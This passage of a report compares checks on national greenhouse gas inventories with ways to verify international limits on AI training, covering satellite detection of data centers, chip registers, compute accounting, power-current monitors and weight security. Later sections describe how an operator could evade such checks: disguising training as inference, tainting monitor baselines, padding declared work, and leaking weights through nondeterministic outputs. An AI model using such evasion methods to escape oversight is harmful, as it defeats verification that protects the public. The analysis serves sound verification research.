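| Nitrous oxide | 2.7 | ± 1.6 | 59% |
| Carbon dioxide from land use | 6.6 | ± 4.6 | 70% |

Emissions estimates are most certain for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Companies sell the fuel and governments tax it, so there is usually a record of the amount. Nearly all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide when it burns, whatever the condition of the boiler.

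Much of the methane from oil and gas escapes by accident, and a few bad leaks can release most of it. Suppose 990 of a region's 1,000 gas wells each leak 1 kilogram an hour and the other 10 each leak 200, for a total of 2,990 kilograms an hour. An inspector who measures 20 wells at random has an 82 percent chance of missing all ten big leaks, and would then estimate the total at 1,000 kilograms an hour.

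Nitrous oxide comes mainly from microbes in fertilized soil, and the amount varies with the soil and the rain. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines assume that 1 percent of the nitrogen in fertilizer escapes as nitrous oxide, but give a plausible range of 0.3 to 3 percent. Emissions from land use are hard to calculate partly because of how they are defined.

Large errors don't always affect whether a country meets its target, because most targets are percentage cuts from an earlier year. If a country's emission factor for coal is 10 percent too high, it will report a fall from 200 to 180 million tonnes as one from 220 to 198, which is still a cut of 10 percent. But errors do matter if the true factor changes and the country keeps using the old one. A government that multiplies its number of wells by a fixed leak rate will report the same methane whether its companies repair their leaks or let them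 get worse.

### Reporting rules from 1992 to Paris

The 1992 climate convention requires industrialized countries to submit an inventory of their emissions every year by April 15. Developing countries had much looser rules about which gases, industries and years to cover. Dhakal and colleagues say many of them still lack the statistical offices to report in detail and on time.

The Kyoto Protocol needed more accurate accounts because its caps were binding. Expert reviewers could replace a doubtful figure with a more conservative estimate. A compliance committee could also suspend a country from trading emission permits, and in 2008 it suspended Greece for several months because its system for compiling its inventory was inadequate. A country that exceeded its cap had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 percent. Canada's accurate inventory made it obvious that its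 emissions were far above its cap, but Canada left the protocol before it had to make up the excess.

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement put all countries under common rules, including China, which had resisted outside review at the Copenhagen conference in 2009. Developing countries get some flexibility if they need it. Each government submits a biennial transparency report with its inventory and its progress toward its target. Technical experts check the report against the guidelines, and the government then answers questions from other governments in a public session.

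According to EnviroNews Nigeria, the reviews are meant to be facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty. Reviewers can point out a missing source of emissions or an outdated emission factor, but may not judge whether a target is ambitious enough. Because they work mainly from what the government gives them, they are better at finding mistakes than at catching a government that falsifies its coal statistics.

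### The first reports, and the missing American ones

The first transparency reports were due on December 31, 2024, and around 90 countries met the deadline, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. By late February 2025, 105 reports had arrived and 90 were still missing, all from developing countries (Pingault and Martius, *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, 2025). The reports that had arrived by April covered about 75 percent of world emissions in 2020, but their data ended in 2022, according to the *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) by the secretariat of the climate convention (UNFCCC).

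By November 17, 2026, 140 parties had reported, experts had completed 112 reviews, and 80 parties had taken part in the public sessions. These counts come from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that the COP31 climate conference failed to adopt. Some of the parties that had not reported are among the poorest countries and small island states, which may report at their discretion. The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* calls the first round a solid start, but notes that governments and campaign groups have paid far less attention to the public sessions than planned. The Paris Agreement has no penalties, so public attention is one of its few sources of pressure.

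The second reports are due on December 31, 2026. On May 20, UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* listed 38 inventories, nearly all from industrialized countries, but no complete report. The European Union's second report is dated November 19, according to InfoEUROPA's *Segundo informe bienal de transparencia de la Unión Europea* (2026). The entries for China and Russia were blank in May. China had until the end of the year, but Russia also had an inventory due in April because it is an industrialized country under the convention.

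The United States no longer submits an inventory. It left the Paris Agreement on January 27, 2026, according to the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025). It remains a party to the 1992 convention until February 27, 2027, so it still owed inventories in April 2025 and April 2026. E&E News' *EPA stopped tracking emissions so this university stepped in* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published one every year since 1997 and never explained why it stopped.

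Other organizations filled some of the gap. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to get the 2025 inventory, which the EPA had already finished (Lyon 2026, *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas*). The EPA appeared not to have started on the next one, so the University of Maryland compiled a substitute with the agency's earlier methods and data. It estimated American emissions in 2024 at about 5.3 billion tonnes, 3.8 percent below 1990. The university could do this because the underlying statistics were available. Its estimate is probably about as good as an official one, but it doesn't commit the American government to anything.

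Some of those data may disappear too. Large American factories, power stations and gas companies must report their own emissions to the EPA each year. In September 2025, the agency proposed ending this requirement for 46 source categories after the 2024 reports, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026). A later EPA rule (2026) moved the deadline for the 2025 reports to October 30, 2026, and deferred the rest of the proposal. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, found the oil and gas industry trying to weaken methane rules while keeping the reporting system it relies on.

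### Methane seen from aircraft and satellites

Methane absorbs sunlight at certain infrared wavelengths. A satellite can measure how much of the sunlight reflected by the ground is missing at those wavelengths, and so how much methane the light passed through. A leak shows up as a plume with more methane than the air around it.

Analysts also need the wind speed to calculate an emission rate from a plume. Suppose a plume 1 kilometer long contains 500 kilograms of extra methane, and the wind blows at 3 meters a second. The wind carries gas the length of the plume in 333 seconds, so the leak must be supplying 500 kilograms in that time, or about 5,400 kilograms an hour. If the wind was actually blowing at 2 meters a second, the rate is only 3,600 kilograms an hour. Wind is often a large part of the uncertainty, because few leaking sites have a weather station.

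The instruments differ greatly in what they can detect. The limits below are approximate and assume good conditions.

| Instrument | What it observes | Smallest detectable leak |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with imaging spectrometers | Sites along the flight path | 10 kg an hour |
| GHGSat and Tanager-1 satellites | Selected sites | 100 kg an hour |
| MethaneSAT satellite (2024–2025) | Whole oil and gas regions | 500 kg an hour |
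| TROPOMI, on a European satellite | Nearly the whole world every day | 10,000 kg an hour |

The most sensitive instruments cover the least ground, so TROPOMI often detects a large plume first and another satellite then searches for the source. MethaneSAT could also measure the combined emissions from many smaller leaks across a region, but its operators lost contact with it in June 2025.

These measurements have shown that official methane figures are often far too low. Sherwin and colleagues (2024) combined about a million aerial measurements of American oil and gas sites in six regions and found that, on average, about 3 percent of the gas produced was escaping, roughly three times the government's national estimate. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2 percent of the well sites caused more than half of the emissions from wells, so an inspector with a small sample could easily have missed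 them. Cusworth and colleagues (2024) flew over hundreds of large American landfills and detected plumes at 52 percent of them. Emissions at these landfills averaged 1.4 times what the operators had reported to the EPA, a comparison that is possible only if operators report their emissions.

Worldwide, the International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2025* estimates that methane emissions from the energy sector are about 80 percent higher than governments report. Satellites have directly observed only a small part of this methane. Jervis and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, used GHGSat's satellites to estimate that 3,114 oil, gas and coal facilities emitted 8.3 million tonnes in 2023, about 7 percent of the roughly 120 million tonnes that the agency attributes to fossil fuels. Much of the rest comes from leaks too small for satellites to detect or from places that no satellite was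 observing.

Satellites that rely on reflected sunlight can't see through thick clouds or at night, and leaks start and stop. If a site leaks one day in five, a single clear pass has an 80 percent chance of missing the leak, and ten clear passes on separate days have an 11 percent chance of all missing it. An image without a plume is therefore weak evidence about a site's emissions for the year, though a plume is good evidence of a leak.

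The United Nations Environment Programme alerts governments and companies when a satellite finds a large methane plume, but they have not usually responded. According to its report *An Eye on Methane 2025*, they answered 12 percent of the alerts, up from 1 percent a year earlier.

### Why fossil carbon dioxide is harder to isolate

Carbon dioxide also absorbs infrared light, but the air already contains more than 200 times as much carbon dioxide as methane, so a plume has to be enormous to stand out.

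A very large power station, emitting 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, releases about 634 kilograms a second. In a wind of 5 meters a second, with a plume 4 kilometers wide, this raises the average concentration between the ground and space by about 2 parts per million, from a background of about 425. A station a quarter of that size raises it by 0.5. The European Union's CO2M satellites are designed to measure the concentration over squares 2 kilometers wide to within 0.7 parts per million, so a single measurement could detect the larger station's plume but not the smaller one's. Averaging many measurements would allow smaller plumes to be detected. But satellites can't total a country's emissions by measuring each source, because cars and home boilers don't produce separate plumes.

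The alternative is to measure how much carbon dioxide the air gains as it crosses a country. Natural flows seriously complicate this, because plants and soils exchange more than ten times as much carbon dioxide with the air each year as fossil fuels emit. A 1 percent error in estimating that exchange would be as large as a tenth of fossil emissions.

Radioactive carbon can help to distinguish carbon dioxide from fossil fuels from that released by plants. Living plants contain a little carbon-14, half of which decays about every 5,730 years. Coal and oil are so old that none is left, and burning them dilutes the carbon-14 in the air. Basu and colleagues (2020) used this dilution to estimate American fossil emissions in 2010 at about 6.06 billion tonnes, with a standard error of about 2 percent. Their estimate was higher than the EPA's but overlapped the top of the agency's range. It depended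 on a network of air-sampling stations that most of the world doesn't have. With similar coverage, scientists might have noticed an error as large as China's missing coal, but probably not a country exceeding its target by 2 or 3 percent.

### Two ways of counting a forest

The world's forests absorb more carbon dioxide than they used to, partly because plants grow faster when the air contains more of it. Governments and scientists disagree about whether to credit this extra growth to humans.

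Most national inventories count all the carbon dioxide emitted and absorbed on land the government has declared "managed". Scientists who calculate the global carbon budget count only the direct effects of human activity, such as clearing or replanting a forest. Suppose a country clears some forest, which releases 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the rest of its managed forest absorbs 20 million tonnes because of changes in the air and climate. The country would report net emissions of 10 million tonnes and the scientists would count 30 million, and both figures would be correct under their own definitions.

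Dhakal and colleagues attribute a difference of about 3.2 billion tonnes a year in 2005–2014 to these definitions. Grassi and colleagues (2023) estimate the whole gap between inventories and the scientists' models at 6.7 billion tonnes a year for 2000–2020, more than the annual emissions of the United States. A government can also improve its figures by declaring more growing forest as managed, without planting any trees. If countries use their own definition to meet a global target that scientists calculated using theirs, they can all report success while the air still contains more carbon dioxide than the target allows.

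The governments' definition is more practical because it uses the area of managed land as a proxy, which every country can apply and others can check on a map. Measurements can show how much carbon a forest gains, but not how much of the gain comes from good management and how much from changes in the air. Under the scientists' definition, each government would have to estimate that split with a model, and reviewers couldn't check the estimate by measuring the forest.

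## AI chips and data centers: what can be seen from outside

The computing power used for AI is much more concentrated than the sources of greenhouse gases, which are too numerous to monitor one by one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025. No instrument outside a data center can count the operations (FLOP) in a training run, but chips use electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so a very large run needs a building that satellites can see. How well satellites can check compliance with a limit on training runs depends mostly on how low the limit is.

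### From a FLOP limit to a building

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, and a violator is willing to spend 100 days on one. The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can sustain about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second.

- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so one chip performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.
- Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by that number gives about 29,000 chips.
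- At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network equipment, the run needs some 40 megawatts.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses a similar 1.5 kilowatts per H100 in an example. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs a hundredth of the chips and power of a 10<sup>26</sup> run, or about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts. An ordinary building can supply that much power.

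This range matters because nobody has agreed on a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training runs above a certain size. One sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>. A 100-day run at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need H100s drawing 400 megawatts. The strictest proposal would also require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, which use about 22 kilowatts.

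Newer chips need less power for the same work. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If it sustains the same fraction of its top speed as an H100, about 12,600 TPUv7s could do the larger run and 126 the smaller one.

Epoch AI compares sites with different chips by converting their computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same top speed. The first five sites in the table are the five with the most power in Epoch AI's catalogue in late 2026. The sixth is a Chinese site that uses Huawei's chips. IT power is the electricity for the computers alone, without cooling. The last column repeats the calculation above using each site's own ratio of power to computing capacity.

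| Site and chip owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Megawatts for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 24 |
| New Carlisle, Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 37 |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 23 |
| Prometheus, Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 25 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 24 |
| Horinger, Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 61 |

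Huawei's chips at Horinger need about two and a half times as much power as those at Colossus 2 for the same work. The same violation would therefore be easier to see at a site like Horinger, at least until Huawei's chips become more efficient.

A violator willing to wait longer can use a smaller building. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a 10-megawatt site could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about eight months. The parties therefore can't convert a limit on FLOP into a single building size without assuming how long a violator would wait. At a site as large as Colossus 2, the same run would occupy only 2 percent of capacity for 100 days, or all of it for two days, and the building would look the same from outside.

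### Cooling units, permits and purchases

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for finding data centers begins with news reports and company announcements, which often name only a county. Analysts then search satellite images of the area for a building with cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units look like boxes with fans on top and stand around the building or on its roof. The generators stand in rows beside it, and the substation connects the site to the power lines. A factory might have any one of these, but the combination is distinctive.

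The cooling units also show roughly how much power the computers use. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI estimated from these fans that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies almost exactly the same figure.

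Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of those figures, so its more cautious error estimate, that the true power is within a factor of 1.4 80 percent of the time, is probably a better guide. Analysts also have to recognize the type of cooling. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

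Permits can provide details about a data center that satellite images can't. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the number of generators, the owner's name and blueprints. Local governments often publish these documents online. Practice varies a great deal between countries, and a government that wanted to hide a site would presumably not publish its permits.

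Satellite images can also show whether a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that analysts checked the Horinger site for blurred colors where fans were spinning, water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, so a government watching the site would have had about 20 months' notice. Heat is another sign of use, and SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says it can capture activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters, according to DataCentreNews UK.

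Outsiders can also estimate who owns AI chips from companies' financial reports. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership first calculates the number of chips sold from the chip makers' reported revenue and average prices. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Analysts divide that half among those customers, then check the result against what each company says it spends on equipment. Governments could learn more by searching customs records for sudden surges in chip imports and requiring banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as Wasil and colleagues suggest.

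### How many of the world's chips Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a catalogue of 13 American sites, which together held about 15 percent of the computing power chip makers had delivered by then. The catalogue now has 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent chance that the true share was between 30 and 79 percent.

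Most of the other half is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and still covers mainly the United States. It acknowledges that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI is a private group that relies mostly on public sources and commercial images, so intelligence agencies with better satellites, intercepted communications and informants can presumably find more.

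It is easier to find out who owns the chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to specific companies. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips would be different. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. Many of these other owners are open about what they do. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, they include smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and government-backed projects. One of them, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centers.

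Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents could perform about 35 training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at once, each taking 100 days. Even when the owner of chips is known, their location may not be, since a company based in one country may keep them in another.

### What the 10-megawatt estimate rests on

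The estimate that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts comes from a single classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real cut-off could lie anywhere in that gap, and a better classifier or sharper images might lower it. The result also leaves out false alarms, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country.

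Data centers below about 10 megawatts can be expected to be hard to identify from outside, because large cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts and smaller sites use equipment that many other buildings also have. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs fade as sites get smaller, assuming about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
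|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

Even cooling towers would produce many false alarms if analysts relied on them alone. About 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. At that rate, a region with 100,000 such buildings would have about 3,000 to check. Analysts would have to narrow these down by the size and number of the towers, or by using other evidence.

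Electricity records are one possible way to identify data centers, which use a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. If these records ruled out 95 percent of the 3,000 buildings, 150 would remain. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 of these mines. To get the records, a foreign government would need the electricity company's cooperation or a spy inside it. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records.

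All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. They say this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

### Finding old chips and tracking new ones

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computation needed for a dangerous model shrinks, searching for undeclared chips will fail before monitoring the chips in declared facilities or preventing the diversion of new ones. Inspectors in a declared facility know which chips they are responsible for and can switch them off as a last resort. New chips come from a handful of factories, whereas anyone searching for undeclared chips has no known set of chips or sites to start from.

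Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are therefore becoming even easier to see, but this helps detect only violators who need a site that large.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed that states track chips instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because such data centers may be hard to detect. They also expect better methods for spreading one training run over many sites, perhaps with as few as 5,000 chips at each, so that no single building would stand out. Chips are harder to do without than a large data center, and states could register each one at the factory, provided that they can prevent smuggling.

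Koopmanschap and Barten accept much of this. If states tracked every new chip, they would need to search for undeclared ones only once, when the agreement began. The old chips would also soon become a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of the world's AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued, chips made before tracking began would provide only about 15 percent of the total after two years. (An agreement that halted chip production would lose this advantage.)

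But a violator needs a certain number of chips, however small a share of the world's supply that is. If states registered 99.9 percent of the 20.2 million chips, they would miss about 20,000. Those chips would need about 143 days for one run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so violating the higher limit would be slow and difficult. In 100 days, however, they could perform 70 runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the limit is high, tracking new chips largely solves the problem that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, but a low limit also requires the first search to be almost perfect.

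Better training methods would gradually turn the easier case into the harder one. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, as in the earlier example, a model that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 3,600 in three years. Many of the old chips will still work then, since AI hardware generally lasts several years. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme covers only specialized AI chips, so it would also miss training on consumer graphics cards if people learned to train large models on them.

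It would also be hard to tell from outside how many old chips were missing. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If it estimates that a company sold a million chips of some type, the true number could be anywhere from about 670,000 to 1.5 million, a range too wide to reveal a few thousand missing chips. The manufacturers' own sales records would give a far more accurate total to compare with what states declare. The longer states wait to start a register, the more old chips they will have to account for. At the current rate of growth, a one-year delay would multiply the total computing power of those chips by 2.6.

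## Training runs and model weights: what only access can show

Inspectors can learn from a register that 10,000 AI chips are in a certain building, but not whether the chips are training a model, running one for customers or simulating the weather. To find that out, they need some access to the building, its data or the people who work there.

### Adding up the computation

Compute accounting starts with how much computation the chips could have done. If each of the 10,000 chips sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, together they can perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 30 days. If the operator declares 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of work, about a third of the capacity is unexplained. Some chips may have been idle or broken, or the operator may have hidden a training run of up to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

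Inspectors can count chips and the hours they ran, but it is hard to establish how fast they ran. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that chips run at from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of their top speed, depending on the task and the software. If the chips in the example sustained 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the declared work would leave 10 percent of their capacity unexplained. At 5 × 10<sup>14</sup>, it would leave 46 percent unexplained.

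Baker and colleagues suggest three ways around this. Inspectors could assume the operator's software was nearly as efficient as possible and calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. An honest operator with slow software would then look guilty, so the inspectors might have to help speed it up. They could also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used, although training software often repeats operations to save memory, which inflates the count. Or they could check whether the pattern of power use over time fits the declared work.

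The larger the data center, the more exact the accounts of its computing use have to be. At Colossus 2, a 2 percent error could hide a 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### Four checks and six kinds of evidence

Compute accounting is only one of four checks that Baker and colleagues consider necessary:

1. The operator really did the work it declared.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The declared data centers did no other large-scale work.
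4. Nobody has undeclared data centers or large undeclared collections of chips.

A violator would evade the weakest check, so perfect accounts at declared sites would not be enough if a state could hide another site. Baker and colleagues, who consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, propose six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

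| Layer | What it records | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The code and data each chip ran | Which models the operator trained or used, and how | Some features exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Traffic that the declared work would not produce | Taps between chips need redesigned hardware, and nobody has solved the analysis |
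| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | More computation than the declared work needs | Early experiments; no complete method |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | Any violation that an employee knows about | Could start soon; reliability unknown |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to agreed questions | Contradictions between employees, or with the declarations | Could start soon; reliability unknown |
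| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked computers | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already exists, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Features built into the chips would reveal the most. With a feature called secure boot, a chip runs only system software that carries an approved digital signature. That software could record every job and sign the record. But the operator holds the chip, and the operator's government may have influence over the company that designed it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

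*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Of the six verification mechanisms, Ansari considers only physical inspection fully deployable now. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and an operator could interfere with them. A secure counter would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and chips containing it would take another four years to become widespread.

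Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. A state with a specialized laboratory could alter one chip but could hardly alter thousands, so it may be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing is a more serious danger, because every chip would have it.

The last three layers depend on people, and large AI projects involve many. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 300 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. With a team of 20 it would be 18 percent, and a government planning a violation would presumably pick a small and loyal team. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a violation. To protect people who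 report, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send employees to an office the inspectors control, and that every visit last the same time so that it does not reveal who has reported.

### Recognizing training from electric current

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports an early test of the sensors, using a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training stands out mainly because the chip uses less power when it updates the weights at the end of each step than during the rest of the step.

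They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with training that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and the software caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. An extra test for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a violator would need more chips or more time.

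A violator might still invent a fifth disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore gave a monitor recordings of permitted work only and had it flag everything else. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if each of 10,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day and would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm.

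The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point, because inspectors have to make them on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later treat training as permitted work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no warning that it was failing.

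Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. Even if the method works across a whole data center, it shows only that training is taking place. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse to complete any of the four checks, because it doesn't identify the model or the data.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

To check that the operator did the work it declared, inspectors could repeat some of it. For a training run, this would go roughly as follows:

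1. During training, the operator saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. It also keeps the code and the data that it used between one copy and the next. For each saved copy it gives the inspectors a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would change the hash, so the operator can't replace the copy later.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose some intervals at random.
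3. The operator brings the files for those intervals to a small data center that both sides trust. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the operator controls what information leaves the building.
4. The computers load the weights from the start of an interval and repeat the declared training.
5. They compare the result with the weights that the operator saved at the end of the interval. Small differences are normal, because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice.
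6. Further tests look for forged records, and the inspectors learn only whether the work passed.

Suppose the operator in the first example covers up the unexplained third of its capacity by declaring training that never took place. If a third of the declared intervals are false, re-running 20 at random will almost certainly expose at least one. If 1 percent are false, the chance is 18 percent. Re-running 20 intervals out of 1,000 would take 2 percent of the original computation.

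But a violator could join the records of two different training runs, so that only the interval at the join is false, and random checks would probably miss it. Inspectors would need a test that takes less computation and that they can run on every interval, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the weights. They could also require the operator to start from random weights and present the data in a random order, which makes it much harder to work backwards from a finished model to a plausible history. Baker and colleagues warn that these defenses have had only limited testing.

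Padding may be harder to catch. The operator could declare a program with many operations that don't affect the result, then skip them in the actual run. Re-running the program would reproduce the declared result, but the accounts would include computation that never happened, and the operator could use that capacity for a secret run. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the code as well as the output.

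### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a record of all the data that enters or leaves a data center. Every cable to the outside world would pass through a device that calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the inspectors. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, would give the operator a copy of what the device sends, to confirm that it contains only hashes. Later, the inspectors would pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, regardless of the amount of traffic.

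The device would make it harder to get the weights from a secret training run out of the building, though it would not stop the run itself. The main remaining leak comes from small differences between one run and the next. Inspectors have to tolerate these differences, so an operator could hide a message in slight variations in the answers its models give customers. The estimated leak is about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte file of weights in under three days.

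Software that makes the chips give identical results every time could reduce this leak to almost nothing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software for a large model. The recording device exists only as a design. It would work only if data had no other way out of the building, such as a radio transmitter or a person with a hard drive.

### Copies of a file

Model weights are probably the hardest thing to observe in any of the four regimes. A hidden warhead is a physical object in one place, and making another requires more uranium or plutonium. Weights can be copied without using up material or changing the original. A terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, which uses no power when unplugged.

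Inspectors have little chance of finding a copy of the weights once it leaves a data center, so they have to prevent copies from leaving. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep the weights inside a data center that inspectors watch closely. The operator could also encrypt the weights so that only monitored chips can read them, if the chips' security features were good enough. Neither measure would reveal a copy made before monitoring began.

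Inspectors might notice a copy of a model's weights if someone uses it on a large scale, since serving millions of people takes many chips. Small-scale use is much harder to detect. Baker and colleagues expect that the power it draws could fall within the sensors' margin of error, and that it would involve too few people for whistleblowers or interviews to be reliable.

Publishing weights is easy to observe. But as Ansari points out, developers can't recall or repair weights once they are published, and users can remove or forge the information about where a model came from. An agreement could forbid publication, and its parties could detect a breach quickly, but by then anyone might have a copy.

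Copying weights also undermines limits on training. A state that obtains the weights from a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP gets the trained model without doing the computation, and its own records would show nothing unusual. Adapting the model to a new purpose (fine-tuning) typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, here less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which could be done in an ordinary building.

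### What a limit on training computation misses

Training FLOP is also becoming a less accurate measure of what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, while one critic calls it obsolete because newer published models can reason well after far less training computation. Both objections could be right, because the computation in the largest runs has doubled about every six months, so more models exceed the threshold, while better methods let capable models stay below it.

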